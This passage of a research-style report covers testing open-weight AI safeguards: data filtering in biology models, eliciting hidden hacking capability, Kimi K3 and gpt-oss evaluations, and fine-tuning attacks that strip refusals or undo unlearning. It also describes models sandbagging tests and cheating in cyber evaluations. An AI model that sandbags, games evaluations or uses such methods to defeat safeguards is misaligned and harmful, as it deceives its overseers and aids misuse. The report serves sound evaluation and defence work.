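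Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2 reads DNA and predicts the next letter of a genome much as a language model predicts the next word. It can help biologists judge which mutations matter, but similar skills could help someone make dangerous viruses worse. Its developers therefore left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes both exclusions and calls filtering the safeguard of choice for such models.

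The exclusion had the intended effect on ESM3-open as supplied. The model became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly worse for other proteins.

Later training can restore at least part of what is missing. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers showed in 2025 that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes can improve some of its dual-use capabilities. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), which also fine-tunes Evo 2 on such viruses, presents the model as a useful controlled baseline because the exclusion was deliberate. But that baseline shows only what the model could do before fine-tuning. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so the improvement could be most of the lost ability or a small fraction of it.

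Casper and colleagues concluded from the evidence available at the time that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it removes a narrower topic. The viruses left out of Evo 2's training data look more like a narrow topic, since the model still learned from the genomes of the organisms those viruses infect and of viruses that infect bacteria.

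The omitted data is also easier to replace than in the experiment with language models. An attacker who wanted to teach a language model about bioweapons would need someone to choose the right papers from millions. For a genome model, much of that work is already done, because public databases sort genomes by species. The supplier therefore can't rely on the data being hard to find, and its assurance depends mainly on how much computing and skill the fine-tuning takes.

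## Testing the model as supplied

Once an outside evaluator knows how the supplier withheld a capability, the next step is to test the model on dangerous tasks without changing its weights. The model's failure on these tasks is strong evidence only if the test would probably have exposed the capability, so evaluators spend most of their effort making that more likely.

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers look for the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach with better prompts, more computing or further training. But there is always some way to do a little better, so testers have no natural place to stop. DeepMind thinks it would probably be too cautious to try harder than the attacker. That view is hard to accept for an open-weight model, because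 attackers can keep trying for years with methods that nobody knew at release.

### The order of work

An evaluator starts by choosing tasks that stand in for the danger, because they can't let a model attack a real bank. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses two kinds of task to test hacking, which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The first is a set of 70 short tasks, whose difficulty runs from what a data analyst could manage to what takes ten years' experience. The second uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step.

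Some of the tasks should be easy, because a test that every model fails can't show how close any of them is to succeeding. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Irregular, which tests the hacking skills of AI models, recorded the first successes by closed models only a few months later.

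Next, the evaluator has to get past the model's refusals. The supplier can provide a version of the model without them. Otherwise testers can reword a request or repeat it, as AISI did when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. Refusals can also have gaps that nobody thinks to look for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release.

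The model also needs tools and enough time, which mostly means enough tokens. A model that can't run code has to write an exploit without testing it. The usual token limits have been too low. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI warns that a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost only about $10.

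A low token limit understates a model's ability most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a skilled person. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could reliably do hacking tasks that would take such a person about 40 minutes. Raising the limit to 50 million extended this to about four hours. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability, so AISI wants evaluators to publish the whole curve of scores against tokens used.

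More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that scores can level off either because extra computing doesn't help with the task or because the test's rules keep the model from using it, for instance by giving it no way to check its work.

Finally, the evaluator runs the same test on a model known to have the capability. If that model fails too, something is probably wrong with the test. If it succeeds, the tasks are solvable, though prompts and tools that suit one model may still hamper another. The evaluator should also check successes for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 it had found in all of its cyber evaluations.

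### What a low score can mean

If the model still does badly after all this, there are four likely explanations, and they tend to leave different traces.

| Explanation | What an evaluator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| The capability is absent | Real attempts that break down at the same kind of step, and little improvement with more tokens or better tools |
| The model refused | Refusals or evasive answers in the transcripts, and a higher score from a version without refusals |
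| The evaluator tried too little | Faulty tools, attempts that ran out of tokens, or a score still rising at the limit |
| The model underperformed on purpose | Strange patterns of error, or a jump in the score after a tiny amount of training |

Most of this evidence is in the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. AISI's *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 of them and found refusals and tool faults that lower a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability.

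Transcripts also show whether the model ever reached the part of the task that tests the dangerous capability. AISI has a range called Cooling Tower for testing attacks on industrial equipment. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the range because it got stuck in the ordinary office network that comes before the industrial part. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

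Even a careful reader can't always tell which skill a model lacks. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 typically stalled at step 11 of another range. AISI said that the record of its progress couldn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The difference matters to anyone relying on the result, because better supporting software might make up for poor planning and let the model use whatever hacking skill it has.

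### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A dishonest supplier could train a model to do it, and a shallow attempt at unlearning could produce something similar by accident. A model might also sandbag to serve its own aims. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models underperformed selectively when told to, and some did so unprompted.

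To test whether a method detects sandbagging, researchers need models that they know have hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) provided a way to make such models. A password-locked model performs badly on certain tasks unless the prompt contains a password. Its developers can enter the password to confirm that the ability is there, while evaluators without the password try to find the ability by other means.

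Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a contest. One team prepared five models, two password-locked and three harmless. Some of the harmless models behaved oddly, such as by switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team of three or four people had 160 working hours to find the password-locked models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal values.

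The evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. They were at least 90% sure that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes. Yew, one of the harmless models, was a weak model padded to look larger, and the evaluators found its failures suspicious because they expected more from a model of that size.

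The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task recovered all of Cedar's hidden capability, and the evaluators changed their verdict. But the same treatment raised a harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 percentage points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The evaluators ended with two out of five, and ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking tasks where Oak, the other sandbagger, was underperforming. Later analysis showed the method would have raised Oak's score on those tasks by about 35 points.

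The contest involved one team of evaluators and two sandbaggers built from the same base model, so it can't give a detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also caution that it may make sandbagging look harder or easier to detect than it is. Models trained directly to underperform leave no reasoning about it in their transcripts, which makes them harder to catch than a model that has to think the deception through. But a password-locked model's ability may be easier to elicit than that of a model protecting a goal. The contest is fairly realistic for judging a supplier's assurance, because it imitates a developer who sets out to fool the evaluators.

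Other methods have had mixed results. One, which looks for scores well below chance, comes from neuropsychology, where doctors use it to detect faked memory loss. On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing will get about 25 right. A score of 10 or lower would happen by luck about once in 7,000 tests, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small language models that had been told to do badly. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B answered E or F 58% of the time. Such a skew might itself be a warning sign, at least in small models that underperform this crudely.

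Testers can also add random noise to the weights to try to disrupt whatever holds the ability back. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that this consistently improved the performance of models instructed to underperform. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it on their password-locked models, the best score with noise was on average 9% above the ordinary score on tasks where the model was sandbagging, and 4% above it on tasks where it wasn't. That difference is too small to show that a model is sandbagging. Classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal values did better. They correctly flagged Cedar but failed on Oak. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites more recent evidence that how well such classifiers work varies from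 model to model, and that they carry over poorly from one kind of deception to another.

An evaluator who has looked for sandbagging and found none has therefore not learned much. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to focus on bringing out the model's full ability by training it on the task, whether or not anyone can prove that the model was hiding that ability.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

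In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, shortly before Moonshot published K3's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills, and with the leading American closed models. The institutes disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

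The first test, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each based on a recent flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The test gives credit for partial progress, and the highest level is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any program. The second test was a range called The Last Ones, an imitation company network with about 20 computers. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network and had up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

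| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The exact ExploitBench scores and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts. In earlier tests, the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten. K3's average of 17 steps includes its complete run, so the other nine must have averaged about 15. Reaching step 17 also does not mean that K3 did half of the work, because, as TechInformed explains, the steps form a largely sequential chain in which the later ones take longer and need more specialised knowledge.

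K3's single success shows, as the institutes say, that it can attack a small, weakly defended network on its own once someone has given it a way in. They add that a real company would be harder to attack, because the test network had a planted route through it, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

K3's score of zero on arbitrary code execution is harder to interpret. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals can't explain the score. The tasks were also possible, since the American models solved about half of them. The institutes don't report checking for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but a model trained to hide its hacking skills would be unlikely to take over a whole network.

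Insufficient effort by the evaluators is harder to rule out. The institutes call their results preliminary and ran only some of their tests, because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Earlier that month, AISI had said that its setup for testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro "likely slightly underestimates" what open-weight models can do, because it had not tailored its elicitation to them. It planned to test K3 the same way, so the caveat probably applies to K3 too. A fixed token limit may also have put K3 at a disadvantage, which the commentator thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, described as slow and apparently "hungry for tokens".

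Irregular tested a copy of K3 that it ran itself. K3 solved several shorter challenges, including some in browser exploitation and memory corruption, and became the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge. It had no confirmed success on FrontierCyber, a set of open-ended searches for flaws in real software. So K3 could write some exploits, and the zero on ExploitBench concerns a particularly difficult kind.

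K3, as supplied in July, most likely lacked the skill to finish an attack on V8. The Decoder suggests that its training data may explain this. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few good exploits. This is speculation, but if it is right, K3 had never learned the skill and was not suppressing it.

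### What a run of failures can establish

Even without any doubts about elicitation, 41 failures would leave room for a model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose that it succeeds with probability *r* at each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest *r* that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is the 95% upper limit:

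upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Failures without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 41 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

By this formula, K3's 41 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 7%, and showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 failures. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 299 attempts would cost about $14,000, which a government institute can afford for one network but perhaps not for every kind of attack it worries about.

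Even a 1% success rate may be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once, and at $46 each the attempts would cost $4,600. The attacker could spread them over a hundred companies, since repeated failures at one company might alert its defenders.

A small number of successes gives an equally imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.3% to 45% after one success in ten attempts and 26% to 88% after six, so the two ranges overlap. If K3's true rate were 10%, it would have failed all ten attempts about 35% of the time. The institutes would then have accurately reported that K3 never completed the network, and readers might have mistaken this for a limit on its ability.

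These figures all assume that trials are independent, but benchmark tasks are not. Every ExploitBench task attacks the same program, V8. If K3 lacked one technique that all V8 exploits need, it would fail all 41 tasks for the same reason, and the 41 failures would amount to little more than one observation. A user who supplied that technique in the prompt might turn many of the failures into successes.

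Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If *ρ* is the correlation between the results of any two tasks, *n* tasks carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With an invented but modest *ρ* of 0.2, the 41 tasks are worth about 4.6, and the upper limit rises from 7% to 48%. Nobody has published the real correlation for K3. Running each task more often wouldn't remove the problem, because the repeated attempts would share the same flaws, tools and instructions. New tasks in other programs would help more.

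The formula also treats the tasks as a random sample of what attackers would try, but the designers picked them, partly because they were practical to score. An attacker will look for the targets where the model does best, so a low average over 41 difficult flaws in a browser is weak evidence that a company running old, badly configured software is safe.

None of this applies to a model that someone has modified. Running the original ten thousand times would narrow the estimate only for the original weights, and further training can add skills they lacked. The institutes measured 32.2% for K3 on ExploitBench. About three months later, Moonshot reported 74.7% for K3.1 Pro, a further-trained successor to K3. That score is close to the July average of the leading American models. But Moonshot had a developer's budget and staff, so we can't tell from this increase how much an outsider would have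 to spend for the same gain.

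## Testing the model after deliberate modification

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. An evaluator therefore has to modify a copy of such a model and test the result.

Developers have rarely tested modified versions of their models before release. OpenAI observed in 2025 that they tended to report how often the released version refused unsafe requests. According to *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), Meta's tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release reportedly involved no tampering. Refusal rates are weak evidence about the modified version a serious attacker would use. A pilot study in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails on abliterated models, which have been edited to remove their refusals.

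Che and colleagues borrow a rule from safety engineering that a structure should be tested under loads at least as heavy as those it will bear in use. For an open-weight model, that means letting testers change the weights, because users can change them too.

### Designing the test

In a worst-case fine-tuning test, the testers act as the attacker, starting by deciding what resources the attacker has. OpenAI assumed someone with strong technical skills, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Testers should also record how many hours they spent collecting data, because experts' time can cost more than chips.

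Testers first remove the model's refusals, then train it for the dangerous task. Removing refusals reveals only what the model can already do, so a test that stops there can't show how hard it would be to add a missing capability.

Fine-tuning is only one way to change a model. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant models against other methods, such as merging and pruning, as hard as a determined attacker would. Kuo and colleagues got past some defences against fine-tuning without fine-tuning the model, so a model that resists one kind of attack may be vulnerable to another.

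The modified model also has to remain useful. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the version of Qwen3-8B that gave the most harmful answers, regardless of side effects, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but retain little knowledge, so the study counted only attacks that largely preserved general knowledge.

Each kind of attack has many possible settings, and a poor choice can make a weak safeguard look strong. Hossain and colleagues let a search program try 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, for a total of 7,560 trials across 21 models and nine attacks. Because the results are noisy, the most successful of the 40 trials will tend to make the model look slightly more vulnerable than it is, so testers should retest that version on fresh questions.

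Few testers could afford thousands of trials on a model with a trillion weights. They could look for the best settings on a smaller model and use them on the larger one, but nobody knows how well that works. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, points out that the cost of an attack depends on the number of steps and the price of each step. Each step costs more on a larger model, but its author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with model size.

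A test should also include a model that is known to have lost a capability, such as one that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. If the testers can't restore the capability in that model, their failure with the supplier's model is weak evidence that it lacks the capability. Success would show that their methods work on at least one model.

Testers should report a curve of capability against effort, because a single pass or fail depends on how much effort they chose to make. The table gives invented scores for two models on a dangerous task.

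| Spent on modification | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| $100 | 60% | 6% |
| $10,000 | 62% | 20% |
| $1 million | 65% | 63% |

With a pass mark of 50%, both models pass as supplied and both fail after a million dollars of modification. The curve shows that almost anyone could restore the capability in model A, while restoring it in model B would take a well-funded team. Casper and colleagues note that researchers measure effort in tokens, steps, computing or human work. Until they agree on one measure, a tester should report all four.

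### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its test before release on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, using its most effective in-house reinforcement learning methods. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, because browsing had substantially raised earlier models' scores. The training material included public and in-house biology questions. OpenAI also used o3 to insert mistakes into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find, because early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most on this task.

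The company compared the result with a version of o3 that did not refuse and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts seldom write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
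| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Troubleshooting 52 protocols that are not online | Worse | Better than all three |
| Four outside tests, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

On questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero before the fine-tuning because it refused to answer. Afterwards it beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols, despite training aimed at that skill. OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuning thus seems mainly to have let the model provide information that it already had or could look up.

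OpenAI did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. This probably makes gpt-oss's lead look larger than it was, which is the right direction to err in when a company claims that its lead is small.

The outside tests came from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, which ran them with OpenAI. They did not cover Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late. OpenAI also thanks SecureBio and the evaluator METR for feedback. But it mentions no outside team that repeated or tried to improve the fine-tuning, the part of the work most likely to understate the danger.

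For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find hidden text. The model could use a command line and a web browser, but OpenAI blocked sites that contained solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless it was given hints, so those tests couldn't measure the differences between the models.

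The fine-tuned model made little use of the browser. It didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. OpenAI also tried training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next moves, but no such method added more than four percentage points. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them.

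Those results describe hacking by open-weight models in the summer of 2025. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network without any fine-tuning by the testers.

OpenAI also looked at data filtering. It had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the data from several biology collections. It had not halved the biology data for o4-mini, a closed model with about the same general ability. After OpenAI removed both models' refusals, they did about equally well in biology. The company concluded that the reduction had brought no easy gains in safety, but suggested that attackers might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

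This is weak evidence against filtering in general. A model can learn a fact from half of the documents that mention it, so halving a collection is very different from removing a subject from it. The two models may also have differed in other ways, unlike the matched pairs that O'Brien and colleagues trained.

OpenAI says its findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. It concluded that the model might slightly increase the biological capability that was openly available, without substantially advancing the frontier. It also warned that small advances could add up, and that even small models might reach its "High" threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

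The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks, because the paper does not state how far below "High" OpenAI had placed o3. In July 2025 the company had already begun to treat another product, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuned gpt-oss was roughly level with a model below the "High" threshold, but not how much more training would have taken it over that threshold.

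Other developers have been slow to follow. In a review first posted in 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. They worry that without common tests of this kind, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that work well only if the model is not modified. Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3.1 Pro a year later again covered only the unmodified model.

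### Independent tests

Anyone can run such tests on published weights, and researchers outside the large companies have done so, mostly on small models. Che and colleagues measured how much a tester misses by not changing the weights. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight points during each one. They also included a model published by the developers of TAR, the method that trains against simulated attacks, for a total of 65. The team tried to recover the biology knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, using five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or internal values.

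The table shows how some of the methods scored on the biosecurity questions of the WMDP test, where guessing gets 25%. The last column rates the quality of ordinary conversation before any attack. ELM is another unlearning method.

| Method | As supplied | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
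| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Tampering raised the score under circuit breaking by 40 points, while the best of five prompt attacks raised it by only two, so testing with prompts alone would make the method look excellent. Every fine-tuning attack took 16 steps or fewer, and a single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The tampering attacks also needed less computing than the best prompt attacks. Only TAR withstood tampering, but that model had difficulty writing fluently.

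All 65 models came from one base model with 8 billion weights, so other models might behave differently. The results are still a strong reason to doubt any claim of unlearning that is based only on testing the model with prompts.

Hossain and colleagues compared more kinds of tampering across more models. The most damaging attack on average was jailbreak-tuning, which builds a jailbreak into the fine-tuning examples. Its mean harmfulness score was 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA, which needs less compute. Jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21 models, so a tester who tried only that attack would have missed the worst result for the other seven.

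Researchers found no simple rule for predicting which models would resist tampering. Fully post-trained models were slightly harder to tamper with than base models in the Qwen3 family, but the reverse was true in the Llama 3 family. A supplier therefore can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

The study measured whether models would give detailed answers to harmful requests. It did not try to teach them a subject they didn't know. Its results therefore bear directly on refusals, but if a supplier claims that a model never learned virology, they show only that the model's refusals won't stop an attacker.

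Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied how the danger hidden by refusals changes with a model's size. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 and 405 billion weights, before and after removing the refusals. No public test pairs truly dangerous questions with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They therefore multiplied two measurements:

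effective dangerous capability = share of WMDP questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests answered.

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the safeguards. Among the Llama models, biology scores on WMDP rose from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals hardly changed them. But removing refusals did increase the share of dangerous requests that the models answered, which was typically below 5% for the original models and reached 95% for some modified ones.

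Most of the original models therefore scored below 0.05, regardless of size. A modified model that answered 95% of dangerous requests would score about 0.52 with the smallest model's knowledge and 0.81 with the largest's. Someone who tested only the released versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest.

Fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals usually lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while editing out the direction responsible for refusals left quality about the same. Multiple-choice scores did not show this damage, so testers who rely on them may overestimate how useful a fine-tuned model would be to an attacker.

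The formula is crude, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The WMDP questions are harmless, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones. The formula also does not correct for guessing. A model with no relevant knowledge that answers 95% of dangerous requests would score about 0.24, because it would guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly. The measure is better for comparing versions of one model than for deciding whether any of them is dangerous.

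### How testers miss successful attacks

TAR's good result in the table came from attacks of at most 16 steps. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked a published TAR model for 1,000 steps and got biosecurity scores above 60%, close to the model's scores before unlearning.

Qi and colleagues mostly repeated attacks from the original study by Tamirisa and colleagues. In that study, two of the three attacks had reportedly failed completely, and the other had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed. The original results fell within the range of their own, but the best run of every attack, which is the one an attacker would keep, exceeded 60%.

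RepNoise is a defense that tries to replace a model's internal values on harmful text with noise. Its developers tested it without shuffling the training examples, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as an undefended one in two of the settings they tried.

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows how much a single seed can distort a comparison between defences. It reports harmfulness scores for RepNoise and BECON under two attacks. Lower scores are better for the defender.

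| Attack and defence | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1, RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Attack 1, BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| Attack 2, RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Attack 2, BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

With only the first seed, RepNoise looks far better than BECON under both attacks, but with either of the other seeds it looks worse. The averages for the second attack are almost equal, but they would also mislead a supplier, because an attacker who made three runs and kept the most harmful model would reach 46.2 against RepNoise and 34.3 against BECON.

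Besides the problem with seeds, Qi and colleagues found that attacks on both TAR and RepNoise were more reliable with standard training software than with the developers' own code. Small changes to the training schedule also helped. They noticed that TAR made the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which could ruin the attacker's model, and that ordinary ways of stabilising training largely removed this protection. A tester who tries only a fixed list of attacks may miss such a weakness, but studying how a defence works can suggest an attack designed for it.

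Even the wording around a question can cause a test to miss knowledge that a model has. An early TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%, with no change to the weights. TAR's developers later found that biology material had got into the data meant to preserve ordinary knowledge, and published a corrected model without this weakness.

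The corrected model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 74.4% before TAR to 4.8%. A narrow set of tests can therefore make a safeguard look stronger and less damaging than it is.

Averages can hide a successful attack as well. The version of Tamirisa and colleagues' study that Qi and colleagues examined reported the mean result of 28 attacks. Twenty were variations on one approach with the same data. Only two used LoRA, and those two largely broke the defence. As an invented example, if 26 attacks leave a score at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the average is about 28%. The defence then appears to work, although anyone who knows about LoRA can get 65%.

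Some testers also stop an attack while it may still be making progress, as O'Brien and colleagues may have done at 10,000 steps. If the model's score on the dangerous capability is still rising when the test ends, the supplier should not treat the final score as the most an attacker could reach. A score that has levelled off is better evidence, but it may only mean that the testers ran out of useful data or chose a poor method.

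### Whether the result is an upper bound

OpenAI wrote that it wanted to understand "the ceiling for adversarial misuse". Its test measured how far OpenAI got, and a ceiling is a claim about how far anyone could get. Let *C*(*b*) be the highest score that any modification costing at most *b* could produce, and let *T*(*b*) be the highest score among the modifications that the testers tried within that budget. Apart from errors of measurement,

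*T*(*b*) ≤ *C*(*b*),

because the testers' methods are only some of the possible ones. More testing can raise *T*(*b*) but can never show that it has reached *C*(*b*). To get an upper bound, the supplier needs a separate argument that attackers with the same budget would not do much better than the testers.

OpenAI had a good argument of this kind, because in 2025 few organisations could match its reinforcement learning, and an ordinary criminal group certainly couldn't. The company had also tried several methods of making the model better at hacking, and none helped much.

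The weak point was expertise in the dangerous subjects. OpenAI admits that its training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The hacking challenges, for example, included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The software supporting the model was also simple. A government laboratory with less skill in machine learning but its own collection of undisclosed software flaws or unpublished biological results might have got further.

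OpenAI also skipped the obvious experiment of training gpt-oss on the documents it had filtered out. It noted that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that such training might bring further gains. It presumably still had the documents. Adding them back would have tested the filter directly and revealed more about the worst case than the comparison with o4-mini did.

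Some evidence supports a more modest kind of upper bound. Che and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could give a cautious estimate of what clever prompts might extract. For 64 of their 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. They then tried a prompt attack that the UK's AI Security Institute had kept secret from researchers outside its team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 models.

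The supposed limit failed once against attacks that the researchers knew and five times against one that most of them didn't. The 65 models were too closely related to give a general failure rate, but the experiment suggests that suppliers could check their own estimates by giving the model to an independent team with a larger budget and keeping the first team's methods from it. The estimate becomes more believable if the second team gains only a point or two, but if it gains twenty, the supplier learns before release that the estimate was too low.

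Fine-tuning may usually extract more capability from a model than prompting does, but one team's fine-tuning results don't establish an upper limit on what another team could extract through stronger tampering.

Suppliers can leave a safety margin between the highest score they reached and the score they would consider dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends more cautious capability limits for open-weight models than for closed ones. Nobody has established how large the margin should be. Repeating attacks that had reportedly failed against TAR raised the score by about 35 percentage points, so a five-point margin would have been too small.

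Qi and colleagues suggest that these claims would be better modeled on the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert using a limited set of common tools. A buyer can use the rating to decide how soon a guard needs to arrive, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe.

A supplier could describe a worst-case fine-tuning test in the same way by stating who attacked the model, what tools and budget they had, and what score they reached. The rating would need a date because attackers' tools improve. Outsiders can check how far OpenAI's 2025 result still holds by fine-tuning the published gpt-oss weights with each new method.

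## Inspecting the weights and the training record

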